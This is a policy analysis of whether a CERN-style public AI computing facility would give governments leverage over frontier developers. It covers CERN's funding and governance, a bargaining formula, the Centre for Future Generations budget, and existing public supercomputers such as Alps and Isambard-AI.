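# Would a CERN-scale public computing facility give governments leverage over frontier AI developers?

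## The CERN comparison and what leverage would mean

A "CERN for AI" would be a public computing facility, paid for jointly by several governments and large enough to train the most advanced artificial intelligence models. The name comes from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The companies that train the leading models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they use computing capacity that they own or rent from other companies.

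One argument for building such a facility is that it might give governments leverage over frontier AI developers, meaning the ability to make a developer accept a condition it would otherwise refuse, because refusing would leave it worse off. Training takes so much computing capacity that a government with a large share of it might be able to ask for outside testing before a release, better security or publication of results in return for access. If the facility did provide leverage, tens of billions of euros in public money would give governments some say over how frontier AI develops. Without it, the facility might still be good for science or for European industry, but a government that wanted safety terms would have to get them some other way.

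### Compute

Compute is the processing capacity that AI models need, both when a developer trains them and when people use them. Engineers count it in chips, in megawatts of electrical power or in arithmetic operations. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips that do the particular arithmetic of AI very fast and in parallel; Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. (The word is an unlucky one here. At CERN an accelerator is a ring of magnets that speeds up particles.)

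A single accelerator would take far too long to train a large model, so developers link many thousands of them into a cluster, with connections fast enough for all the chips to work on one calculation. The whole calculation, from start to finished model, is called a training run. Max Reddel and Pataki estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a European project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. They would spread the chips over at most five campuses, joined by high-bandwidth links.

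A training run costs much less than the cluster it runs on. Suppose a cluster has a useful life of four years and a run occupies all of it for three months, or a sixteenth of that life. A developer who rented the cluster for the run would pay very roughly a sixteenth of its cost, plus electricity and the owner's margin. The owner has to pay the whole cost at the start and then keep the cluster busy for the other 45 months. Developers help with that because their need for compute is continuous: they run experiments between large training runs, and they need capacity to answer customers' questions with finished models. Much of this capacity comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run data centres at the largest scale and rent them out.

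### What CERN costs and what it asks for

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) came into force in September 1954. Article VII requires each member to pay in proportion to its net national income, averaged over three years, and lets the governing CERN Council, where each member has one vote, cap any state's share. A state that joins later also makes a special payment towards what the others have already built. Slovenia, which became a full member in June 2025, owed CHF 4.1 million for this.

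CERN set its 25 member states' contributions for 2026 at CHF 1,232 million in total. Germany pays 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom 15.1, France 13.0 and Italy 9.6, which together make up 58 per cent. Estonia pays about CHF 2 million. CERN spends somewhat more than its members contribute because it has other income. It spent CHF 1,398 million in 2025, against a final budget of CHF 1,490 million, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

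This money's best-known purchase is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets about 100 metres underground. It accelerates protons to nearly the speed of light and collides them inside detectors. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* puts the laboratory's materials costs for building it at CHF 4,332 million. An older CERN breakdown adds CHF 2,178 million for personnel, for a total of CHF 6,510 million. The detectors cost about CHF 1,500 million in total. The collaborations of research institutes that run the experiments paid most of that, from funding separate from CERN's.

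These sums are modest by AI standards. The International Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes spending €30–35 billion on computing infrastructure over three years, an annual rate about seven times CERN's in 2025.

The time scales differ even more. The CERN Council approved the LHC in December 1994, and the first beam circulated in September 2008, nearly fourteen years later. Despite that wait, the LHC's proton collisions, now at 13.6 teraelectronvolts, are still the most energetic that any laboratory has produced. A cluster of AI chips that arrived fourteen years after its approval would be obsolete. Newer chips would overtake even a cluster that arrived on time within a few years, so a computing facility would have to keep buying chips to maintain any standing it gained from being the biggest.

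The two CERN rules that matter most for the comparison are in Article II of its convention. CERN must not concern itself with work for military requirements, and it must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. Both rules bind the organisation itself. Under Article VI, anyone from outside whom the Council invites to work at a laboratory is subject to the authority of the laboratory's Director-General and to any general conditions the Council approves. This is the closest the convention comes to setting a condition on the use of a shared machine.

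CERN's structure gives no single government much to bargain with, though. The Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government, and Germany pays a fifth of the contributions but has only one of 25 votes. CERN's founders took some trouble to prevent control by any one member, so a CERN for AI built on the same model would be unlikely to let a particular government, or even the European Commission, set terms for developers.

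Physicists most likely accept the terms because they have no alternative, though this is an inference. The LHC is the only machine that produces collisions at the highest energies. No company sells collisions at 13.6 teraelectronvolts, and no physics department could buy the equipment to make them. CERN closed the LHC at the end of June 2026 for an upgrade that should last until about 2030. Until it reopens, there will be no such collisions, and physicists who depend on new data from it will have to wait.

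Physicists also accept CERN's terms because they give up little by doing so, which weakens the comparison. Academic scientists build their careers on publications, so they already want to publish. The four largest LHC experiments submitted 253 papers in 2025. Presumably few particle physicists want to do secret weapons research at CERN either. But a company that sells access to its models would be giving its methods to competitors if it published them. CERN's record shows that researchers accept easy terms in exchange for a machine they can't get elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether anyone would accept hard ones.

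### How the phrase spread

The psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus is usually credited with the idea. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he first proposed it publicly at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. That July he argued for it in a New York Times opinion piece, which Asharq Al-Awsat also ran. He wrote that university laboratories were too small for the hard problems of AI, and that corporate ones spent their resources on narrow questions such as where to place advertisements. He looked "with envy" at CERN and proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. The piece doesn't use the phrase "CERN for AI". It mentions OpenAI, which had about 50 staff, as an example of an open effort that was tiny by comparison.

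Marcus later wrote that the proposal met with "relatively little response". By October 2023 he had shifted to supporting a CERN for AI safety, and he recalled the 2017 idea as one about AI for medicine, which the original piece mentions only in passing.

European researchers took up the phrase more persistently. CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, launched in June 2018 with a vision document that CLAIRE says 600 senior researchers and others had signed. It wanted a network of centres across Europe, with a new central facility that had "Google-scale", CERN-like infrastructure. Holger Hoos, one of its founders, described an institute that would host up to 800 researchers, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*; some of his colleagues preferred a more distributed network. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls for publicly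 owned and operated infrastructure. The same page lists publications on the idea, including India's 2018 national AI strategy and a June 2023 letter to the Financial Times that dismissed the idea as rhetoric.

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for a second term as President of the European Commission, promised in her political guidelines to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". About seven months later, in February 2025, she used the comparison for a different project. She announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres funded with public and private money, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). In her speech, quoted by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, she called this public-private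 partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" and said it would let all of Europe's scientists and companies develop very large models.

Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, had campaigned for the idea and accused the Commission of playing with words. They list six features behind CERN's success: a treaty, independence from industry and from any one government, a council with both scientific and political delegates, stable long-term funding, concentration in one place, and a flow of visiting scientists who take home what they learn. They add that CERN takes only public money, which is nearly right (it recorded CHF 13.9 million of donations in 2025). None of the six features is a power to set terms for outside companies. If anything, independence from industry concerns influence in the opposite direction, since its purpose is to keep private interests out of CERN's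 decisions.

### Three different proposals

So the label covers projects that have little in common. Darryl Wright had already complained in a course project from late 2023 that some of the proposals were vague and that it was unclear how far they relied on the same mechanism. At least three of the proposals need to be considered separately when assessing leverage.

In the first, a CERN for AI is a research laboratory, which is what Marcus and CLAIRE had in mind. The facility can hold its own scientists and visitors to rules on publication or safety because they work there. Private developers outside it remain under the same rules as before. The laboratory might influence them indirectly, for instance by finding safety methods that they choose to adopt, but it has nothing to withhold from them.

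In her 2025 speech, von der Leyen described a different kind of facility, one that companies would use to train their own models. The hope of leverage rests mainly on this version, because the operator would have a contract with the developer and could put conditions in it.

The third version would put development itself into public hands. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes the idea in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* as pooling the resources of many countries and companies into a single civilian effort to develop AI. He supports it but isn't sure it is the right overall plan. If one project replaced private development, its rules would apply to everyone working at the frontier. But the companies would first have to give up their own programmes, and some law or agreement would have to stop them or others from starting new ones outside the project.

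Some real proposals combine more than one type of facility. Reddel and Pataki want a public institute that trains large models itself, sells them and pays dividends from the sales to member countries and companies, and partners with private firms on its less sensitive work. Most of this describes a laboratory with a commercial arm, which would compete with frontier developers and supply computing to few of them.

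### A test for leverage

The following test is a device made for this reference and does not come from the literature. It treats a public offer of compute as a bargain and asks what the developer would lose by turning it down. A developer accepts a condition if

V = q(m − p) + D ≥ K

where

- q is the amount of compute on offer, say in accelerator-hours (one chip for one hour);
- m is the market price of an accelerator-hour, and p is the price at the public facility;
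- D is the value to the developer, over and above the market price, of capacity that it could not get elsewhere in time;
- K is what the condition would cost the developer.

V is then the whole value of the offer compared with the developer's outside option, the best supply it can get if it refuses. If a developer needs q accelerator-hours and can buy them anywhere, refusing the public offer means paying qm to a commercial supplier. If it accepts, it pays qp and also bears K. Accepting is the better choice when the saving, q(m − p), is at least as large as K. If commercial suppliers have sold out and the developer would lose money by waiting for them, the public offer is worth more than the saving, and D is the extra value.

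Suppose next that the public facility charges the market price and that supply is available elsewhere. Then m − p and D are both zero, so V = q × 0 + 0 = 0, whatever the value of q. The developer will accept only conditions that cost it nothing, such as security measures it already has. By the definition above, the facility would have no leverage, even if it were ten times as large.

In a hypothetical case, a public facility offers a developer 100,000 accelerators for 100 days, or 240 million accelerator-hours, when the market price is $3 per accelerator-hour. In return, the government wants the developer to hold back its next model for a month of outside testing, a delay the developer expects to cost it $1 billion. If the facility also charges $3, the developer saves nothing and goes elsewhere. At $2, it would save $240 million, or $480 million if it were offered twice as many chips and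 could use them all. Neither saving covers the cost of the delay, so it still goes elsewhere. But if no other supplier can deliver for six months, and waiting that long would cost the developer $3 billion more than it would save in rent, it accepts at either $2 or $3.

The facility's size therefore affects leverage in two ways. A bigger facility can offer a larger q, but this matters only if its price is below the market price, and only up to the amount the developer can use. It can also raise D if the market is short of large blocks of capacity and the facility has one ready. (A public purchase big enough to exhaust the world's supply of chips would also raise m for every buyer, but no one has proposed a facility that large under the CERN name.) D depends at least as much on timing and on what competitors offer, so a medium-sized facility with free capacity during a shortage could have more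 leverage than an enormous one during a glut.

If an accelerator-hour costs the government about as much to supply as it costs anyone else, a $240 million discount costs taxpayers about $240 million. The government could instead offer the developer the same sum in cash, on the same condition, to spend at Amazon. Cheap public compute is therefore a conditional subsidy. That may well be a sensible policy, but the government doesn't need to own a data centre to pursue it. Ownership adds to the government's bargaining power only if the government can supply compute more cheaply than the market does, or if D is large.

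The formula simplifies by putting a single sum of money on conditions that a company may refuse on principle or accept for the sake of its reputation. It also assumes that everyone knows the numbers, but a developer has every reason to exaggerate K. K also has to include the cost of moving software to unfamiliar chips and the risk of relying on a provider that answers to voters, though neither is a condition in the ordinary sense. Still, rough guesses at the five quantities are usually enough to tell a large V from one near zero.

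For a physicist at CERN, V is about as large as it can be. The LHC's collisions have no market price, so V depends entirely on D, which is the value of a whole line of research. K is close to zero. Physicists would probably accept much stricter terms than they have now.

That depends on other people's plans as well as CERN's. The laboratory's next project is a collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel, costing around CHF 15 billion, which the Council is due to consider in about 2028. China has been considering a similar machine. A CERN brochure quotes Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness as saying that CERN's future could be in jeopardy if the Chinese collider started operating first. Physicists would then have a second place to take their experiments, and D would shrink for each of them who could get access, even though CERN's own collider would be the same size.

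## What €30-35 billion would buy: the Centre for Future Generations plan

The most detailed published budget for a CERN for AI comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Reddel and Pataki wrote the 2024 plan with their colleagues Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos. The plan calls for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, the same number Reddel and Pataki ask for elsewhere. Each superchip contains two GPUs, for a total of 400,000. The Centre found that similar proposals would cost between €25 billion and €110 billion, so its own €30-35 billion is near the low end.

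The Centre listed its assumptions in a footnote, so anyone can check its calculations. The total of €31.5 billion over three years holds up, but some of the individual cost estimates are wrong. Correcting the one for electricity is relevant to the question of leverage.

### Checking the budget

| Item | Assumption | Published (€ billion) | Recomputed (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | 13 | 13.00 |
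| Interconnect | 28% of the chip price within racks, 15% between racks | 5 | 5.59 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per MW, for 470 MW | 6.5 | 6.58 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 | 4.50 |
| Energy | €0.07 per kWh | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Other operations | Lump sum | 1 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 31.5 | 31.53 |

The 470 MW is what engineers call critical IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment itself. The Centre assumes that the equipment draws 80 per cent of this on average, and that the whole site uses 1.25 units of power for each unit that reaches the computers, mostly because of cooling. The two factors happen to cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the site draws 470 MW on average. Three years contain 26,280 hours, so the bill is

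470,000 kW × 26,280 h × €0.07 per kWh = €0.86 billion

The Centre's chart shows €1.5 billion. An electricity price of about €0.12 would produce that figure, so the Centre may have changed the price in one place and not the other, but this is a guess.

The chart's figure for interconnect, the cables and switches between chips, is too low. It gives €5 billion, but 43 per cent of €13 billion is €5.6 billion, or €6.1 billion if the 15 per cent applies to the price after the first markup. The two errors almost exactly offset each other, so they barely change the total.

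Correcting the energy line lowers its share of the budget from nearly 5 per cent to under 3. Even doubling the plan's electricity price would add less than €0.9 billion over three years. People often object to building in Europe because, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out, industrial electricity there costs roughly twice as much as in America. About 80 per cent of the money goes on chips, cables and buildings, most of it before the facility does any useful work. Running the machines after that costs relatively little, and leaving them idle would waste far more of this investment than it would save in electricity.

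### The price of a gigawatt

The published capital costs total €24.5 billion for 470 MW, or about €52 million per megawatt. The recomputed line items give €54 million per megawatt. At the lower rate, a facility with 1 GW of computing equipment would cost €52 billion to build. Three years of electricity and other operations would add about €4 billion, plus the researchers' salaries.

Other estimates are lower. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey put a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Part of the gap may come from what each figure counts: if the gigawatt includes cooling, only about 800 MW reaches the computers, which would cost €42 billion at the plan's rate. Woodward and Rogoyski also put a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3–5 billion, so four would cost $12–20 billion, well below the Centre's €24.5 billion for the same number of GPUs. These figures rest partly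 on a consultancy's estimates and may refer to older chips. Still, the Centre's budget looks more likely to be too high than too low, and a government that bargained well might get the same cluster for less.

Size is the bigger difficulty. The Centre designed its cluster to match the leading companies by 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. It belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Its power capacity is either 1.6 times or twice that of the Centre's whole project, depending on whether Epoch's figure includes cooling. Woodward and Rogoyski put Colossus 2 at about 550,000 accelerators, with a stated plan to reach a million. The Centre's 400,000 could also be split across as many as five campuses of 80,000 each, though the plan permits fewer and larger ones. The order still looks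 big next to other public projects, since it equals about four of the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

One company's largest site is also a small part of what the industry is building. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Not all of this is for AI, but at that rate they would spend the Centre's entire three-year budget in under three weeks. When the Centre published its plan, it used Microsoft's spending of $19 billion a quarter for comparison. At that rate, the budget equalled about five months of Microsoft's spending.

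The Centre knew that private plans were growing. Its report mentions a Google order for 400,000 GB200 superchips, twice the number in its own plan, and press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a 5 GW supercomputer for 2028 to 2030. At the plan's rate, that machine would cost about €260 billion. The Centre therefore asked for enough money to put Europe among the leaders in 2026, but did not claim that the same money would keep Europe there in 2030.

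### How quickly a fixed budget falls behind

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives rough costs for the computing clusters behind each generation of OpenAI's GPT models, which rise about tenfold each time. In 2023 dollars, a GPT-4 cluster cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and a GPT-5 cluster would cost $1–10 billion, GPT-6 $10–100 billion, and GPT-7 $100 billion to $1 trillion. A training run costs about a tenth as much as its cluster. The later figures are predictions from cost trends and company plans, and they are imprecise, since each range spans a factor of ten.

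Under Belfield's price bands, the Centre's €24.5 billion would buy a GPT-6 cluster, in the lower part of the range. OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Model names are a marketing decision and the bands may not match real costs, but a European facility approved now would presumably open when developers were already building for the generation after GPT-6.

How long that gives the cluster depends on how fast the cost of keeping up grows. Epoch AI measured the cost of the final training run for frontier models, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's life that each run used. Woodward and Rogoyski report that this cost has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. Capital spending is a more direct measure of what clusters cost, and the four companies' total rose 77 per cent from 2025 to 2026. The table applies each rate to the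 Centre's cluster, assuming that the cost of keeping up grows equally fast.

| Growth rate used | Growth per year | Years until costs are ten times higher | Cost of an equally competitive cluster after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, 2025–26 | 1.77 times | 4.0 | €135 billion |
| Frontier training runs since 2016 | 2.4 times | 2.6 | €339 billion |
| Frontier training runs since 2020 | 3.5 times | 1.8 | €1,050 billion |

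The bottom row is hard to believe, and mostly suggests that the recent trend can't last. Woodward and Rogoyski think growth may already be slowing as power, capital and data become harder to find. But even the slowest rate puts the facility a full generation behind after four years, and the middle rate does so before the three-year budget runs out.

Maintaining the facility would also be expensive. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the Centre's follow-up report, assumes that AI chips last four years on average. Replacing a quarter of the chips and interconnect every year would cost about €4.6 billion. Salaries, electricity and other operations would add €2.1 billion. The total, after rounding, is €6.8 billion a year, nearly five times what CERN spends. Because newer chips do more work for the same money, the facility would grow more powerful even as it fell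 in the rankings.

The facility would still have some use after slipping down the rankings. A three-month run on the whole cluster would cost about €1.6 billion, counting a sixteenth of the cluster's cost plus electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that frontier models will cost $1–3 billion each in late 2027. The facility could therefore probably complete one frontier-sized run at that point, if all other work there stopped for three months.

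### What the Centre wants the compute for

They would be unlikely to agree, because the Centre wants several teams to work in parallel. It argues that Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies by using the same methods, because those companies have more experience, years of private know-how and better infrastructure, and will keep these advantages. It wants the institute to fund between three and ten research programmes that companies neglect, all aimed at trustworthy AI. It accepts that many would fail.

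Their examples include systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, systems mathematically proven to stay within set limits, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained model works by finding patterns in its internal calculations. The institute would also train large models, partly to earn money and partly because its researchers need the practice. If the programmes shared the GPUs equally, each would have between 40,000 and 133,000.

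Petropoulos and colleagues later added a rule that at least a quarter of spending on compute and staff would go to foundational research, because they expect money to shift towards quick results otherwise. The rest would go to scaling up promising methods, to applications such as cybersecurity and managing electricity grids, and to hardware, which could include tamper-resistant features that help verify how people use AI chips.

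The institute would have some influence on companies by setting an example. The Centre hopes it would be so open about its models that customers would come to expect the same from other providers, putting economic pressure on them to match it. A developer that refused might lose European public-sector contracts, for example, and that loss could outweigh the value of a discount on GPUs. But this influence depends on the institute making models that customers want to buy, and the size of the cluster contributes to it only indirectly.

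The Centre considers having the institute rent chips from foreign cloud companies instead of buying them, but concludes that this would be risky because it would create dependence. A frontier developer could object to renting from a group of European governments for the same reason.

### Who would set the terms

Petropoulos and colleagues would give control to a board of political representatives from the member countries, and companies could only advise. The European Commission might hold one more seat to break ties. The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area states together with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. A large contributor such as Germany would then have more say than it has at CERN, where every state has one vote.

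This is fairly strong public control, but the plan keeps the board away from daily business and gives an executive director full authority over operations. The Centre worries that governments would otherwise use the board to favour their own industries. Two boards of independent experts would check the institute's work against its mission and advise on the release of its models. Under a safety and security framework, the rules would tighten as the institute's own models became more capable.

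Under the plan, rental is an operational matter. The institute's leadership would make the best use of its servers by renting out spare capacity to private companies "during periods of oversupply", with no safety conditions attached. Elsewhere, the plan would bar companies that are on sanctions lists or have worrying ties to governments the members don't trust. The proposal treats rental as a way to use idle machines, though the board could presumably require every tenant to accept outside testing as a matter of strategy.

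The plan comes closer to bargaining with companies over the models themselves. If a model were too dangerous to publish, the institute would license its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to trusted firms in return for funding. It could attach conditions to those licences, and firms might accept them if the models were good enough. But frontier developers have their own models, so they would have little reason to sign.

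### Can a landlord who needs tenants be strict?

In the Centre's plans, renting out the cluster would bring in extra income in good times. The 2024 report also presents it as a fallback, to reassure governments about the risk of a large investment: if Europe turns out to be too late to compete, the institute could recover most of its investment by renting the cluster to companies and academics "who are still starving for compute".

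The plan's budget averages €10.5 billion a year, about three-quarters of what the EU spends annually on Horizon Europe, its research programme. The Centre thinks it unrealistic to move that much money within the EU budget, and suggests that member states might borrow jointly. The institute would then, it says, have to be designed to pay for itself.

At 80 per cent use, the cluster would supply about 11.2 billion GPU-hours over four years. As a rough estimate from the corrected budget, the operator would have to charge about €2.50 per GPU-hour to cover capital costs, electricity and other operations, or about €2 if the buildings last twenty years. Only about 10 cents of that is electricity, so once the operator has bought the chips, almost any rent above 10 cents is better than letting them stand idle.

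Suppose the market price is also €2.50, other suppliers have capacity, and a developer that wants 100,000 GPUs for a year refuses a month of outside testing. Both sides know that the operator has more to lose from the refusal. The developer can rent elsewhere at no loss, while the operator would save about €0.1 billion in electricity but lose €2.2 billion in rent, about a fifth of its average annual budget.

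The operator could offer a discount, but that would reduce the income that is supposed to repay the loan. It can impose strict terms and still recover its full costs only if D, the extra value of capacity that a developer can't find elsewhere in time, is large. Developers would then queue, and the operator could turn one away and rent to the next. The fallback assumes a shortage like this. But in a general shortage the institute's own researchers would also have a use for every chip, while in a glut the institute would have GPUs to rent and nobody who needed them badly.

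A larger facility may make this worse. A small one can fill up with universities and start-ups, but very few companies could rent 100,000 GPUs for a year, and those companies have the most alternatives. Academics would accept almost any condition, much as physicists do at CERN, but they couldn't pay €2.50 per GPU-hour for 400,000 GPUs. Some companies may value the facility for reasons besides price, such as the pharmaceutical and semiconductor firms that Petropoulos and colleagues mention as needing very secure computing. D could well be positive for them, but imposing a condition on drug companies would not constrain frontier AI.

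The funding plan reduces the pressure at first. Petropoulos and colleagues want most of the initial money to come as firm commitments from the EU, governments and private partners, and they advise cautious budgeting for rent and licence fees. An operator with its costs already covered could afford to leave a few thousand racks unused rather than loosen its terms. But they also warn that the first €35 billion can't sustain the institute indefinitely. The chips would start to need replacing in the fourth year, just after that money runs out, and by then the cluster would probably have fallen well behind the private ones. Governments that wanted to keep strict terms would have to promise the renewal money, about €4.6 billion a year for hardware alone, without counting on income from tenants.

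### The reply to being outspent

The Centre published its follow-up report in early 2025, a week after OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced the Stargate Project, a joint venture to invest $100 billion in American data centres, with more to follow. Petropoulos and colleagues called defeatism the wrong response. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company with modest resources by American standards that had just released a very capable model. They thought progress now came less from training ever larger models to imitate human text and more from reinforcement learning (letting a model practise and rewarding it for good answers) and from giving models more time to work on each question. They believed a newcomer with good ideas could exploit this change. Their claim was that the richest competitor wouldn't automatically win, not that money had stopped mattering.

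Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed cluster could, after three years, train a model that would have needed more than 20 times as many chips at the start. But companies with larger clusters benefit from the same algorithms, at least once these become public. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

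The 2026 evidence broadly fits that description, though the best measurements cover only cyber attacks. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The British and American government AI testing institutes compared it with the best closed American models, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. One test used 41 recent weaknesses in V8, a piece of browser software. The best closed models managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of their choice, on an average of 20, while Kimi K3 managed it on none. Another test simulated a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

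That is a large gap, though the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison doesn't quite reflect the versions customers use. But Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the V8 test, up from 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is narrowing, and they cite Stanford's AI Index for a similar trend between the United States and China more generally. So DeepSeek's success wasn't a fluke, and developers with less money can stay close to the leaders, though so far they haven't overtaken them.

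This may be good enough for the Centre's main purpose. Interpretability research needs capable models to study, but last year's are often sufficient. The 2024 report suggests that if open models keep up with closed ones, the institute should build on them and put less effort into training its own.

The reply is close to self-defeating as an argument for leverage. If clever methods can replace large clusters, a developer that refuses a public cluster's terms can also make do with less compute, and D falls. If they can't, compute remains worth bargaining over, but the institute has 400,000 GPUs in a market where four companies plan to spend $725 billion in a year. Belfield, whose own proposals use access to chips as the main incentive, writes that significant algorithmic improvements would make them "much less motivating".

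## Public supercomputers that have already trained language models

The Centre's cluster is only a proposal, but European governments already own large supercomputers, and researchers have trained language models on some of them. Users of Jean Zay in France, Alps in Switzerland and Isambard-AI in Britain have accepted public terms in exchange for compute. Their experience provides some evidence of which terms a government can get, and from whom.

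### BLOOM and Apertus

In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government paid for and the national research centre, CNRS, operates. The final training run took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours, according to the project's technical paper, *BLOOM* (2022). The model card in *Stronger Together* (2023) lists the French government, the AI company Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations as funders.

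Training BLOOM was cheap by the standards of frontier developers at the time. At €2.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the break-even price for the Centre's much newer cluster, the run would cost €2.7 million. Belfield's price bands imply a cost of $10–100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released eight months after BLOOM.

BLOOM was still respectable among open models. It has 176 billion parameters (weights), about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. On a set of English-language tests, it generally did worse than OPT, Meta's open model of similar size, when the prompt contained no worked example, but it matched or beat OPT when given one.

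BigScience gave BLOOM away under a licence with 13 restrictions on harmful uses, which it based partly on its own ethical charter. The restrictions bind anyone who downloads the model. BigScience describes them as its own compromise between open access and responsible use, so France doesn't seem to have required them in exchange for the use of its supercomputer.

Switzerland's project was larger. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to train Apertus on Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 superchips with one GPU each. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that training the larger of Apertus's two versions, with 70 billion parameters, took about three months in 2025. The training ran on up to 4,096 of the GPUs and used more than 6 million GPU-hours.

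A common approximation puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the parameters times the tokens (word fragments) in the training data:

BLOOM: 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³

Apertus: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

Apertus, which came three years after BLOOM, therefore needed about 16 times as much computing, but it still wasn't close to the frontier. At €2.50 per GPU-hour, its training run would cost about €15 million. Belfield's bands, which were predictions in this case, imply $100 million to $1 billion for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month before Apertus came out. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) listed a cluster of 100,000 comparable GPUs at Elon Musk's xAI, which could in principle have supplied Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours in two and a half days.

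*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Apertus team left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied opt-outs from January 2025 to copies of pages that others had collected years before. The team used a training method that makes a model less likely to repeat its training text word for word. It published the weights, the code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the training data.

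A commercial developer would probably object to much of this. Openness and legal compliance were the Swiss team's reason for doing the project, so K, the cost of the conditions, was about zero, much as it is for physicists at CERN. The team calls Apertus a first release. By April 2026 the computing centre was preparing Alps for newer model designs and for data other than text.

### How Britain shares out Isambard-AI

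Britain divides Isambard-AI, its supercomputer at the University of Bristol, among many users. The machine has 5,448 GPUs, of the same type that Alps uses, and draws less than 5 MW, according to *Isambard-AI* (2024). Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, made up the £300 million first phase of a national programme, the AI Research Resource, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The grant for Isambard-AI runs from October 2023 to December 2029.

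UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, decides who gets time. The University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes. The last column below shows how many GPUs the largest award on each route would keep running non-stop.

| Route in 2026 | GPU-hours | Duration | Open to | Equivalent GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months | Researchers in UK organisations | 5 |
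| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | 9 |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | UK researchers and developers in priority areas of science | 160 over a year, 320 over six months |

Users pay nothing for the compute, though businesses on the Open Access route have to fund part of their project's costs. The largest award is 3 per cent of the roughly 48 million GPU-hours the machine can supply in a year. An award of that size would have been enough to train BLOOM, but it is less than a quarter of what Apertus used.

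A separate government programme, Sovereign AI, offers selected British start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours each. In its first three months, it received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if it had no other users.

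The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* are fairly strict on paper. Users must share their useful results with the public and may not do research for private or commercial gain. They must also give the university information about their work if it needs to check compliance. The university can halt a program, suspend a user or, for a serious breach, close the account.

A ban on commercial use is hard to reconcile with awards to start-ups. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* even describes Rapid Access as support for developing AI products before they reach the market. The ban may cover selling a product but not developing it, or the start-ups may have separate agreements.

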